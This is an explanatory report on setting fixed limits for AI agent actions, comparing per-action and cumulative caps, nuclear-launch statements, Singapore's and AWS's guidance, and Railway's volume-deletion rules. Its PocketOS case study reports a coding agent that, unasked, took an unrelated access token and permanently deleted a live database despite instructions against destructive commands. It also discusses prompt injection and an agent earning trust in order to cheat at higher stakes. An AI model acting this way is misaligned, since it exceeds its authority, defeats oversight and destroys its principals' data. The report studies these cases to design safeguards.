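# Drawing the line around actions too consequential for any AI agent to take alone

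## What a fixed ceiling has to specify

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can act on other software as well as produce text. For example, an agent connected to a bank account can make a payment, while a chatbot can only draft the instruction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. In its sample of nearly a million such actions, software engineering accounted for almost half, and customer service, sales, finance and online commerce for a few percent each. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes text, images or audio for people to use, from agents, which can plan and take actions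 without a person stepping in.

Agents act through *tool calls*, which are individual requests to outside software, such as to send an email or delete a file. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the steps. The model receives a list of functions with a description of each. When it needs one, it produces a short structured text with the function's name and the values to fill in, such as a payee and an amount of $420 for a payment function. The software around the model reads that text, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. Because ordinary software carries out the payment, that software can compare the amount with a limit before any money moves.

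A *fixed ceiling* is a limit on what an agent may do without a human decision. It does not rise because the agent has a good record, though the people in charge can change it for other reasons, such as growth in the business. The ceiling protects the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for and whose losses count.

### Why a good record does not raise it

Many designs for managing agents let permissions widen with good behaviour. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own level. The agent begins by observing, then produces isolated drafts that a person reviews in full, then drafts that a person endorses before they take effect, and finally works independently under monitoring. It moves up a level only if it needs fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, its correction rate is below a set threshold,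 and a person authorises the promotion. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

Users also widen an agent's permissions without any formal scheme. People with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (in about 9% of its turns, against 5% for new users), which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. That may be right for a long programming task, but monitoring does little once a payment has gone out.

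A system can widen an agent's permissions as it earns trust and still keep a fixed ceiling on what it may do alone. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels of trust, from drafting only to free execution with audits afterwards, but requires human approval for legal commitments, refunds above a threshold and hiring decisions, however much trust the agent has earned elsewhere. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, describes a similar approach in the official guidance, with autonomy expanding from low-risk tasks as security controls mature while people keep meaningful oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that takes a different approach. Every job submission currently waits for approval, but evidence of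 reliability could eventually allow a class of submissions to run unattended, which a fixed ceiling would rule out for any action above it.

The case for holding some actions back is that a good record is weak evidence about a rare, very large action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. An agent with that mix and 1,000 faultless calls has taken about eight irreversible actions, and perhaps none of them was large. Eight successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 31% (0.69 to the eighth power is about 0.05). The record is even weaker evidence if the agent is behaving well at low stakes in order to be trusted with high ones. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this incentive for agents that sell services and can restart under a new identity. A better record brings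 the agent more entrusted value, *v*. If the agent can take a share θ of that value, earns a fee *f* per dollar on honest work and pays a cost κ to restart, then cheating beats one period of honest work whenever (θ − *f*)*v* is greater than κ. For illustration, if the share is one half, the fee is 5% and restarting costs $20,000, cheating loses money at $10,000 of entrusted value but beats that period's honest income above roughly $44,000. A cheating agent also gives up future business in the model, so a growing record does not make cheating certain. But it does increase the amount the agent could take, and a ceiling limits that amount however good the record becomes.

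### The six parts of a rule

Suppose a company allows an agent to pay up to $500 at a time without asking, and the payment system accepts 1,000 payments a day from it. The agent can then pay out $500,000 a day without breaking the rule, and ten agents with the same permissions could pay out $5 million. A $20,000 invoice can go through as forty payments of $500. Dividing a large action into smaller ones that each fall within a limit is called *splitting*, and it can happen unintentionally, such as when a supplier bills in instalments.

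The $500 figure is a *per-action limit*, which software checks against each action separately. The company lacks a *cumulative limit*, which caps the running total over a stated period. A usable rule has six parts, which the table specifies for this company.

| Part of the rule | Question it settles | The payment rule, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Which tool calls count? | Every transfer of money out of the company, including refunds and card purchases |
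| Unit of measurement | What does the rule measure? | US dollars, at face value |
| Threshold | How much is too much? | More than $500 in one payment, or more than $5,000 in total |
| Aggregation rule and period | What goes into the total, and over how long? | All payments by all the company's agents, from every account, in any 24 hours |
| Point of enforcement | Where does the check take place? | In the payment service that holds the bank credentials |
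| Outcome at the line | What happens to the request? | It waits for the finance manager, and lapses after a day without an answer |

Under these terms, the company's agents can pay out up to $5,000 in 24 hours without a human decision, which is 1% of what the first agent alone could spend before.

The *aggregation rule* determines which actions, agents and accounts to add together, and small changes in its wording greatly change the real limit. If a $5,000 daily total resets at midnight, agents can pay $5,000 at 11:59 and another $5,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this but still permits about $1.8 million over a year. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, note that short windows limit bursts of activity and longer ones limit sustained campaigns, so a company worried about both needs two totals. They also simulate fifty purchasing agents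 that each obey an order cap but together exceed what their owner can tolerate, which is why the total should count across agents.

Money is a convenient unit for a ceiling because amounts can be added together. For actions without a price, *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, scores each action from 0 to 1 by how irreversible its consequences are. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorisation scores 1. The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a set budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. If each message scored 0.2, a budget of 2 would allow nine messages, and the tenth would trigger the pause. The weakness is that the score measures how permanent an effect is but not how large, so a message to one person and a message to a million could both score 0.2.

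A written instruction to the model is a poor way to enforce a ceiling. The model may fail to follow it, and a stranger may override it through *prompt injection*, planting instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Larsen and Moghaddam accept that policy text alone cannot restrain such a model. They let only one component call outside systems and put the check there, in ordinary code that reads a verified copy of the rules. Only designated people may edit those rules, except that an automatic controller may lower a skill's trust level. The check identifies which skill the agent is using but does not read the content of the request, so a threshold on refunds would need another check that reads the amount.

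When an agent's action reaches the line, the software can refuse it, delay it or ask a person. If it asks, it needs a rule for what happens when no one answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide control of agents, lets the action continue if a person approves it and ends it if they reject it. If no one answers in time, the action either ends or stays on hold, as the organisation chooses. If silence counted as consent, the action would go ahead after a delay without anyone having approved it.

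Anthropic warns that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and would prefer that people be well placed to monitor and intervene. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the mechanism as approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" by reflex after too many prompts. It proposes blocking some actions outright and allowing low-risk ones automatically, so that only the rest reach a person. This objection applies much more to low ceilings than to high ones. If only irreversible calls needed approval, and they made up 0.8% of all calls, as in Anthropic's sample, a person would be asked to approve eight calls in every thousand.

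### Names, numbers and standards

A rule can draw its line by naming an action, by setting a number or by stating a standard such as "irreversible".

A ceiling that lists actions by name is the easiest to enforce, because software can match the function in a tool call against the list, and everyone knows in advance what is on it. The news site TechInformed reports that the official guidance gives system resets, network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records as examples. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* adds permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. But a list omits whatever its writers did not foresee, and an agent that can run general commands on a computer can delete a record without calling any function with "delete" in its name. Some entries are also vague, because someone still has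 to decide which records are critical.

A numerical limit covers every action that its unit can measure, including actions nobody foresaw, and two people with the same log will agree on whether the agent crossed it. It doesn't cover harms that its unit can't measure. A dollar limit, for example, allows an email that discloses a patient's medical history, because the email costs nothing. The exact figure is also always a little arbitrary, since $501 is not meaningfully different from $500, and once people know the limit, they can stay just below it.

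A standard has the widest reach, because it covers actions that no one listed and harms that no single unit captures. But someone has to apply it case by case, as fast as agents work. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents as they work, the developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve file uploads, which are marked "always", and lets the agent scroll a page without asking, because scrolling is marked "never". Clicking a button is a "maybe", since a click can open a menu or confirm a purchase, so a second language model judges whether the user must approve it. The hard cases are therefore all decided by a model that can make mistakes. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) would allow for such uncertainty by letting an agent act alone only if the estimated probability that the action is authorised is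 high enough, with a higher threshold for more severe actions. A system might require 90% for moving a meeting and 99.9% for signing a lease. Someone still has to produce the estimate, and the answer can depend on facts outside the request, such as whether a backup exists, which made the difference in the PocketOS deletion.

In practice, designers mix the methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which an agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is in a set of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. The set turns a standard into a list that software can check. Its examples are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. The formula does not specify whether "cost" means the present purchase or all purchases so far, and the $500 agent shows why the difference matters. Whichever method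 they use, designers should draw the line beforehand. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reports that the official guidance explicitly requires system designers, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

### Irreversibility and scale

Guidance often puts "high-impact" and "irreversible" in the same phrase, but an action can be either one without the other. Four actions by a company's agent show the combinations:

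- It renames a file in a folder that keeps old versions. This is small and reversible.
- It emails one customer the wrong delivery date. This is small and irreversible, since the customer has read it.
- It moves $2 million between two of the company's own accounts. This is large and reversible, since the company can move the money back that afternoon.
- It pays $2 million to a fraudster, who withdraws it. This is large and irreversible.

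A ceiling on irreversible actions alone would stop the email but allow the internal transfer. A ceiling on dollars alone would stop both transfers, including the harmless one, and allow any number of emails. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade agents' tools by whether their effects can be undone, but they say this grade does not replace an assessment of severity. They note that an action can do serious harm even where someone can make amends, because people may suffer its effects in the meantime.

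*Compensation* is a later action, such as a refund, that makes up for some of the harm without restoring the earlier state. The *residual loss* is the loss that remains after every available recovery and compensation. If a company cancels a $10,000 order and gets $8,000 back, its residual loss is $2,000. A ceiling on residual loss would account for permanence and size in a single figure, but it would require estimating, before the agent acts, how much the company could later recover.

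Trivial actions can also add up to serious harm. Sending 50,000 mistaken emails is a serious incident, even though each email is only a nuisance and every tool call may look the same. Anthropic's 0.8% figure cannot capture this, because the company's researchers had Claude classify tool calls one at a time and had no reliable way to link calls from customers' agents into longer sequences.

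## Lines drawn in words: nuclear launch and "irreversible actions"

### A line around one action

A ceiling needs no unit of measurement or running total if the permitted number of actions is zero. The United States and China drew such a line when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in its English account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

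The same two documents also contain a standard for military AI, but they word it differently. In the American account, the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the Chinese account, the need is for "a prudent and responsible attitude". The difference may be only in translation, and it hardly matters because almost any government could claim to meet either version. By contrast, if software launched a nuclear weapon on its own, nobody could claim that the launch had been under human control.

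Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it a basic principle to build on. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

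The Lima statement is incomplete as a rule. It identifies the action and sets the threshold at zero, but it provides no point of enforcement and no consequence for crossing the line. Neither government's text defines "human control" or provides for inspection.

Congress put a related policy into law a month later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The act passed the House by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This covers the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the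 President" on nuclear use. The section contains no penalty and no duty to report.

### What "the decision" covers

Several steps lead up to a nuclear launch. Sensors detect a possible missile, someone judges whether the signal is real, and someone ranks the possible responses and their targets. The president chooses, and crews check the order and carry it out. Suppose software does all the judging and ranking, and the president has a few minutes to accept or reject its first recommendation. On a narrow reading of the Lima statement, the decision is under human control because a person approved it. On a broader reading, it is under human control only if the president had the time and information to reach a different answer.

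A simple calculation shows how much the earlier steps can affect the decision to launch. Suppose the software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000, while the true chance of an attack each day is one in a million. Over a million days, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. The president has the same formal power over the launch whether the screen shows "99% detection rate" or "999 in 1,000 such alarms are false", but would probably use it differently, and whoever designed the screen would have influenced the choice.

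Section 1638 does not settle this, because its principle of "positive human actions" covers how people carry out the president's decision, while the Lima statement covers the decision itself. A system that launched missiles automatically on the president's order would violate that principle but could satisfy the Lima wording. A president who always endorsed the software's recommendation could satisfy both, as long as people then carried out the order.

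The campaign group Encode, which says it helped develop the provision, reads it more broadly than its words require. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, says the provision allows AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation under human control. But the text concerns the *security* of early warning networks, which could mean only keeping intruders out of them, and it never mentions software that interprets a warning. It does list more efficient planning as an opportunity for AI, and planners prepare the options that a president later sees. The section presupposes that the president gives final authorisation.

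On any reading, the Lima statement still bars software from ordering a launch by itself. Both governments could accept that because neither wanted an automated launch. But companies do want their agents to delete files, write to customers and make purchases, often thousands of times a day, so a rule for agents has to separate the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones.

### Singapore's checkpoints

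Singapore's government tried to do this with a standard. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The country's digital ministry, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance to organisations and a "living document". Its central recommendation on approval is that organisations should define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". IMDA suggests four kinds:

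- **High-stakes actions and decisions**, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, and doing anything that may trigger liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.
- **Outlier behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
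- **User-defined boundaries**, such as a user's wish to approve purchases above a certain amount.

The only figure in the list is in the delivery route example, where it illustrates odd behaviour rather than the size of a harm. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval for a payment above "a predefined amount", but it lets the organisation set the amount. It also doesn't specify who approves, over what period payments are added together, or whether payments by several agents count towards the same total.

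The framework's examples also differ on when an agent needs approval for a payment. The list of irreversible actions includes payments, so an agent paying $5 for parking should ask first. Under the example with a predefined amount, the agent can pay without asking if the organisation has set the amount at $50. The examples don't contradict each other, because IMDA offers them as illustrations for organisations to adapt, but two companies could both follow the framework and only one of them require approval for the same payment.

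IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The lists of changes in the May and June texts differ only in a case study from the drug company MSD. The four kinds of checkpoint are almost the same as in January, but IMDA made a more important revision to the factors for assessing risk. In January, it asked only whether someone could easily reverse a change to data or systems. It now also warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers "downstream obligations", such as a contract or a sale. For example, an agent can quickly delete a purchase order from its own company's records, but the supplier may still be entitled to payment.

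IMDA also expanded its advice on checking whether approvals work. The January version recommended regular audits without describing them. Version 1.5 suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean they are approving by reflex. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. A very reliable agent would also produce a low rejection rate, so the rate needs to be read together with response times or a check of the approved actions. These measurements also need a steady flow of decisions, which nuclear launches don't provide.

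Two case studies in version 1.5 show how organisations use the discretion that IMDA leaves them. Dayos, a business software company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored every type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review it. Based on these scores, the agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. Another 30%, such as corrections to the way systems exchange data, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

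Dayos treats every action in its lowest tier as reversible, and IMDA's account concludes that errors there can be corrected "without any lasting damage". That seems too strong for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to salary records for an hour, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the employee may already have read the records. Dayos reviews a sample of these actions every two weeks, which would help it find such a mistake but not undo the disclosure.

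The other company, Terminal 3, specified a numerical limit. Its payroll agent calculates salaries and checks expense claims before paying staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets the maximum total for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If base salaries came to $400,000 and the director allowed a 5% margin, the agent could transfer up to $420,000 that month. This fixed ceiling has a unit, a threshold, a period and a point of enforcement, and the director sets it again each month regardless of the agent's record. It works well for payroll because the right total is known in advance to within a few percent. Agents that answer customers or negotiate with suppliers rarely have such a predictable total.

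### What software companies write for their own agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes guidance for customers who build agents on its systems. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of that guidance, divides actions into three tiers. Agents take "low-risk and reversible" actions autonomously. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but an operator is informed. Actions that are "high-risk or irreversible" need explicit human approval.

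Because the guidance uses "or", every irreversible action goes to a person, however small. With "high-risk *and* irreversible", large but recoverable transfers could proceed without going to a person. The guidance gives no figure for the boundary between medium and high risk.

A companion page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a different baseline. Read-only operations need no approval, and "low-risk writes" (small changes to data) need one reviewer's approval. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, which may come from one reviewer, from several (as in two-person approval) or through a separate channel. This page doesn't give figures for the size of an action either. It also conflicts with the three tiers. Renaming a file in a folder with saved versions is a low-risk, reversible change, so an agent can do it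 autonomously under the tiers but needs a reviewer's approval under the baseline.

AWS is much more precise about how to apply a standard once someone has chosen it. It recommends that ordinary rule-based code make the final decision on how risky a request is. A language model's assessment can inform that decision but should not settle it, because the model is open to prompt injection. If reviewers do not respond in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or fall back to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. AWS also limits standing approvals, which let later requests through without review if they match a pattern a reviewer has already approved. Each should cover a specific command, form of input or resource, rather than all future operations of a given type.

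Rule-based code cannot look up whether an action is "high-risk". To follow this advice, someone first has to translate the standard into names and numbers, and in doing so makes most of the real decisions about the ceiling.

Tencent, the Chinese company that develops the Hy models, has made such a translation for its programming agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, the agent can by default read files without approval but needs approval to edit files, run commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. Users and organisations can loosen the defaults for projects they consider less risky.

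These rules clearly define when the agent must ask for approval but do little to define how much one approval permits. An engineer who approves editing at the start of a session may have authorised two changes or 500. A cumulative limit, such as requiring new approval after every 50 edited files, would fix this but would bring back some of the interruptions that Tencent designed the session rule to avoid.

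### Three actions, applied to each standard

Suppose a company's agent is about to delete a test database, email 400 customers and sign a one-year lease on a small office. The Lima statement clearly covers none of these actions, since none is a nuclear launch. The table shows how the other written standards apply.

| Standard | Delete a test database | Email 400 customers | Sign a one-year lease |
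|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's checkpoints | Ask, if the deletion is permanent | Ask, because it sends communications | Ask, because it may trigger liability |
| AWS's three tiers | Act alone, if low-risk and reversible | Ask, because nobody can unsend the emails | Ask, if high-risk or irreversible |
| AWS's baseline for critical decisions | Ask, because it deletes data | Ask, because it is external communication | Unclear, because no example fits |

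Readers would disagree most about the database. One careful reader would let the agent delete it alone, because a script can rebuild it in ten minutes and nothing of value would be lost. Another would object that the script would restore only the structure, not the difficult cases that testers spent three weeks entering by hand. Both accept the same standard but disagree about the facts, and the name "test database" doesn't show who is right. The AWS baseline would prevent this dispute because its list includes deletion, but the company would then need a person to approve deleting even an empty database.

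All three standards would have the agent request approval for the emails, but people could disagree about what the reviewer is approving. A reviewer might read one template, check the list of recipients and approve all 400 messages together. Someone could object that the agent fills in a different price and delivery date for each customer, so the reviewer has approved a template without seeing the messages. AWS's limits on standing approvals would matter if approving the batch counts as a standing approval, but its guidance does not specify whether a batch is one operation or 400. Reading every message would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. The standards also provide no way to connect 400 separate replies that an agent sends over a week, even if each contains the same mistake.

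How to classify the lease depends on what "irreversible" means. Suppose the rent is $3,000 a month and the company can leave on two months' notice. One reader would say that signing is irreversible, because the company immediately owes the landlord something and cannot withdraw its signature. Another would say that it is mostly reversible, because the company can give notice at once and lose $6,000 of a possible $36,000. IMDA's new sentence on contracts supports the first reader, but it applies equally to the sale of a $5 notebook. Asking whether the lease is "high-stakes" does not help much either, since $36,000 is a large commitment for a corner shop and a trivial one for a bank.

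The company could settle some of these disputes in advance by recording which databases a script can fully rebuild, treating any batch of more than 20 emails as one action that needs approval, and measuring a lease by the most it could cost. A formal grading of tools, such as the one by Waghmare and Sufi, could settle others. But each of these steps replaces part of the standard with a list or a number.

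### Why keep a standard at all

The lease is also the best argument for standards. No list of actions in IMDA's framework or AWS's guidance mentions leases, and an agent that signs one through an electronic signature service makes no payment that day. A list of payments, deletions and emails would therefore not cover the signature. A $500 limit on payments wouldn't stop it either, because the first month's rent might not be due for weeks. The phrase "actions that may trigger liability", which appears in both versions of IMDA's framework, covers the lease even if nobody thought of leases when writing it.

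A standard also works well when many organisations must follow the same rule. If IMDA had set a national limit of $500, it would have stopped routine payments at a bank while allowing a small shop's agent to spend a week's profit. Splitting a purchase into smaller payments is also less likely to defeat a standard, because a reviewer applying the word "high-stakes" can treat forty small payments to one supplier as one large purchase.

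That last advantage depends on a reviewer seeing the forty payments together. Software that classifies each request separately will treat them as forty small payments, whatever standard it applies. A standard's flexibility therefore helps most when people are designing the rule or judging an agent's conduct afterwards. When the agent is about to act, it needs an answer within seconds, and the software has only the names, numbers and records that someone gave it.

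A sensible arrangement would use lists and numbers for the actions a company expects and a standard for the rest. How the company treats an action that fits no list then becomes important. IMDA's version 1.5 recommends denying by default any new action for which the organisation has no approval policy. Under that default, the agent could not sign the lease until someone had considered whether agents may sign leases at all. This will cause delays, which will be greatest in the first weeks, when the agent often tries to use tools that nobody has yet classified. A company in a hurry may be tempted to approve whole categories at once, which is the kind of blanket approval that AWS warns against.

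## The PocketOS deletion: when the same command can and cannot be undone

Whether a company can undo a deletion depends on facts outside the command, such as whether a copy of the data exists elsewhere. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. Under Railway's rules at the time, the deletion was permanent, but Railway recovered the data about two days later.

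### The deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a long post on X the next day. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both quote the post, which gives this sequence:

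1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking anyone, to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom web addresses.
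4. With the token, it sent a single command, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's *application programming interface* (API), which lets programs send instructions to Railway directly. Railway's software asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume that held the live database. This took nine seconds.

Some outlets have the dates wrong. Futurism says Crane posted on Friday 24 April, but he posted on Saturday the 25th and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* correctly dates the deletion to the 24th.

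Railway confirms the main facts. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, reproduces the command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume. The evidence about why the agent did this is weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text, which may not match what caused the action.

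The agent also quoted an instruction prohibiting "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and `volumeDelete` isn't a git command. Anyone reading the instruction would understand that its purpose covered deleting a database, but software that checked commands against a list of git operations would have allowed it.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that nothing had warned him that a token for managing web addresses could also delete production volumes. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already let customers restrict a token to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but he conceded that the easiest path through Railway's setup produced a token with access to the whole account. A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but one restricted to production might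 not have, because the restrictions, as he describes them, limit where a token works rather than which commands it can run.

### Four ways to lose a database

A Railway customer had made a similar mistake by hand on 13 April. The customer wrote on Railway's support forum that they had tried to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one with `volumeDelete`, but deleted the one that held the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). They asked for any snapshot that Railway's infrastructure might hold. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery window in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. For those deletions, Railway queued the request and emailed the customer a link to cancel it.

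In April, a person who deleted a volume by clicking had time to undo it, but a person or program that deleted it through the API did not. Agents tend to work through the API, as Abdelwahab notes, so they were especially likely to delete volumes with no recovery window.

Railway removed this difference within a week of the PocketOS deletion. On 1 May, it announced that API deletions would also wait 48 hours, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not destroy data with one request (Railway, 2026).

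The new rule covers deleting a volume but not deleting the data on it. In May, a children's science education business lost its bookings, customer details and financial records to a `DROP SCHEMA` command, which deletes a group of tables from inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, its representative, docrocket-mad, asked Railway to check for the offsite copies that Abdelwahab's post had described. The forum's accepted answer was that Railway's safeguards did not apply. The PocketOS agent had deleted a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, but in this case the volume was intact and the database had correctly carried out a valid command.

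In *Production Data Loss*, a third customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), described replacing a volume on 7 May and losing its contents. The reply was that a *deleted* volume would be recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had *wiped* it, which erases the contents but keeps the volume.

| Route to the loss | In April 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume in the dashboard | Recoverable for 48 hours | Recoverable for 48 hours |
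| Delete the volume through the API | Permanent, according to Railway's staff | Recoverable for 48 hours |
| Wipe the volume | Permanent, and the volume's backups go too | Unchanged |
| Drop the tables from inside the database | Recoverable only from the customer's own backups | Also recoverable from a continuous archive, if the customer had switched it on |

All four routes leave the company without its database, and an agent with broad enough access could take any of them. A rule that required approval only for `volumeDelete` would now cover a loss that is easy to reverse but miss two that are not.

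Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on the host. DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* and Akamai's *Delete a volume* both warn that deleting a volume is irreversible. NetApp storage systems keep a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. A company that lets its agents delete volumes because Railway keeps them for two days would need a different rule for a database on DigitalOcean.

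### Where the copies were

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, mainly because of the backups. In passages Financial Express quotes, he wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the agent deleted the database and its backups together. He cited a line in Railway's documentation, and Railway's *Backups* does warn that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Abdelwahab writes that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He writes that the agent's command set off a chain of deletions that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

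These accounts are partly compatible. Crane could be right that the backups he knew about were in the volume, and Abdelwahab could be right that a copy survived elsewhere. But it is not clear whether PocketOS's own backups were deleted or only looked unavailable. If Railway needed to start delaying their deletion, the command must have been able to delete them.

It is also unclear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab only implies that the offsite backups saved the data, while the forum answer to docrocket-mad mentions a snapshot. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has "all their data" back. An offsite copy from the previous night would have lacked Friday's bookings, so either Railway copied the database very frequently or it recovered the deleted disk before anything overwrote it. The second explanation would also explain the `DROP SCHEMA` answer, because a method for recovering deleted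 disks would not help when the disk had not been deleted. A regular offsite copy from the day before would have contained the missing tables.

The two April deletions are harder to reconcile. If Railway kept offsite copies of every customer's data, it should have had a copy of antjanlaban's, yet the employee who answered did not mention one. Perhaps the employee didn't know about the copies, or Railway reserved them for disasters affecting many customers at once. Crane's post spread widely, and he had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, which may have gotten him help that a customer on the support forum did not get. Whatever the reason, the same command on the same host was permanent for one company and, eleven days later, reversible for another, before Railway announced any change to its rules.

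A company cannot rely on help of that kind when it decides what an agent may do alone. In *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database software, Railway warns that if someone deletes a project or volume, only copies the customer has exported and stored elsewhere will survive. The guide does not mention disaster backups. Docrocket-mad complained that the blog post about PocketOS had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does", a complaint that seems fair.

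### What the restoration did not undo

For most of the weekend, nobody at PocketOS knew whether the data still existed. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his 27 April announcement that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered.

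In the meantime, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup. Computing reports that Crane spent a whole day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. It also describes a 30-hour outage, but the service may have been completely down for less time than that. Crane used the figure for how long he had been waiting for an answer, and the old backup provided at least partial service. Even so, the rental businesses had to do hours of emergency work, which restoring the database did not undo.

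The hours spent rebuilding bookings are a residual loss. Suppose 50 rental businesses each spent six hours on this, at $30 an hour. Together they would have lost $9,000 in labor even if Railway returned every record. PocketOS may also have had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend, because a restored copy doesn't include records added after the deletion.

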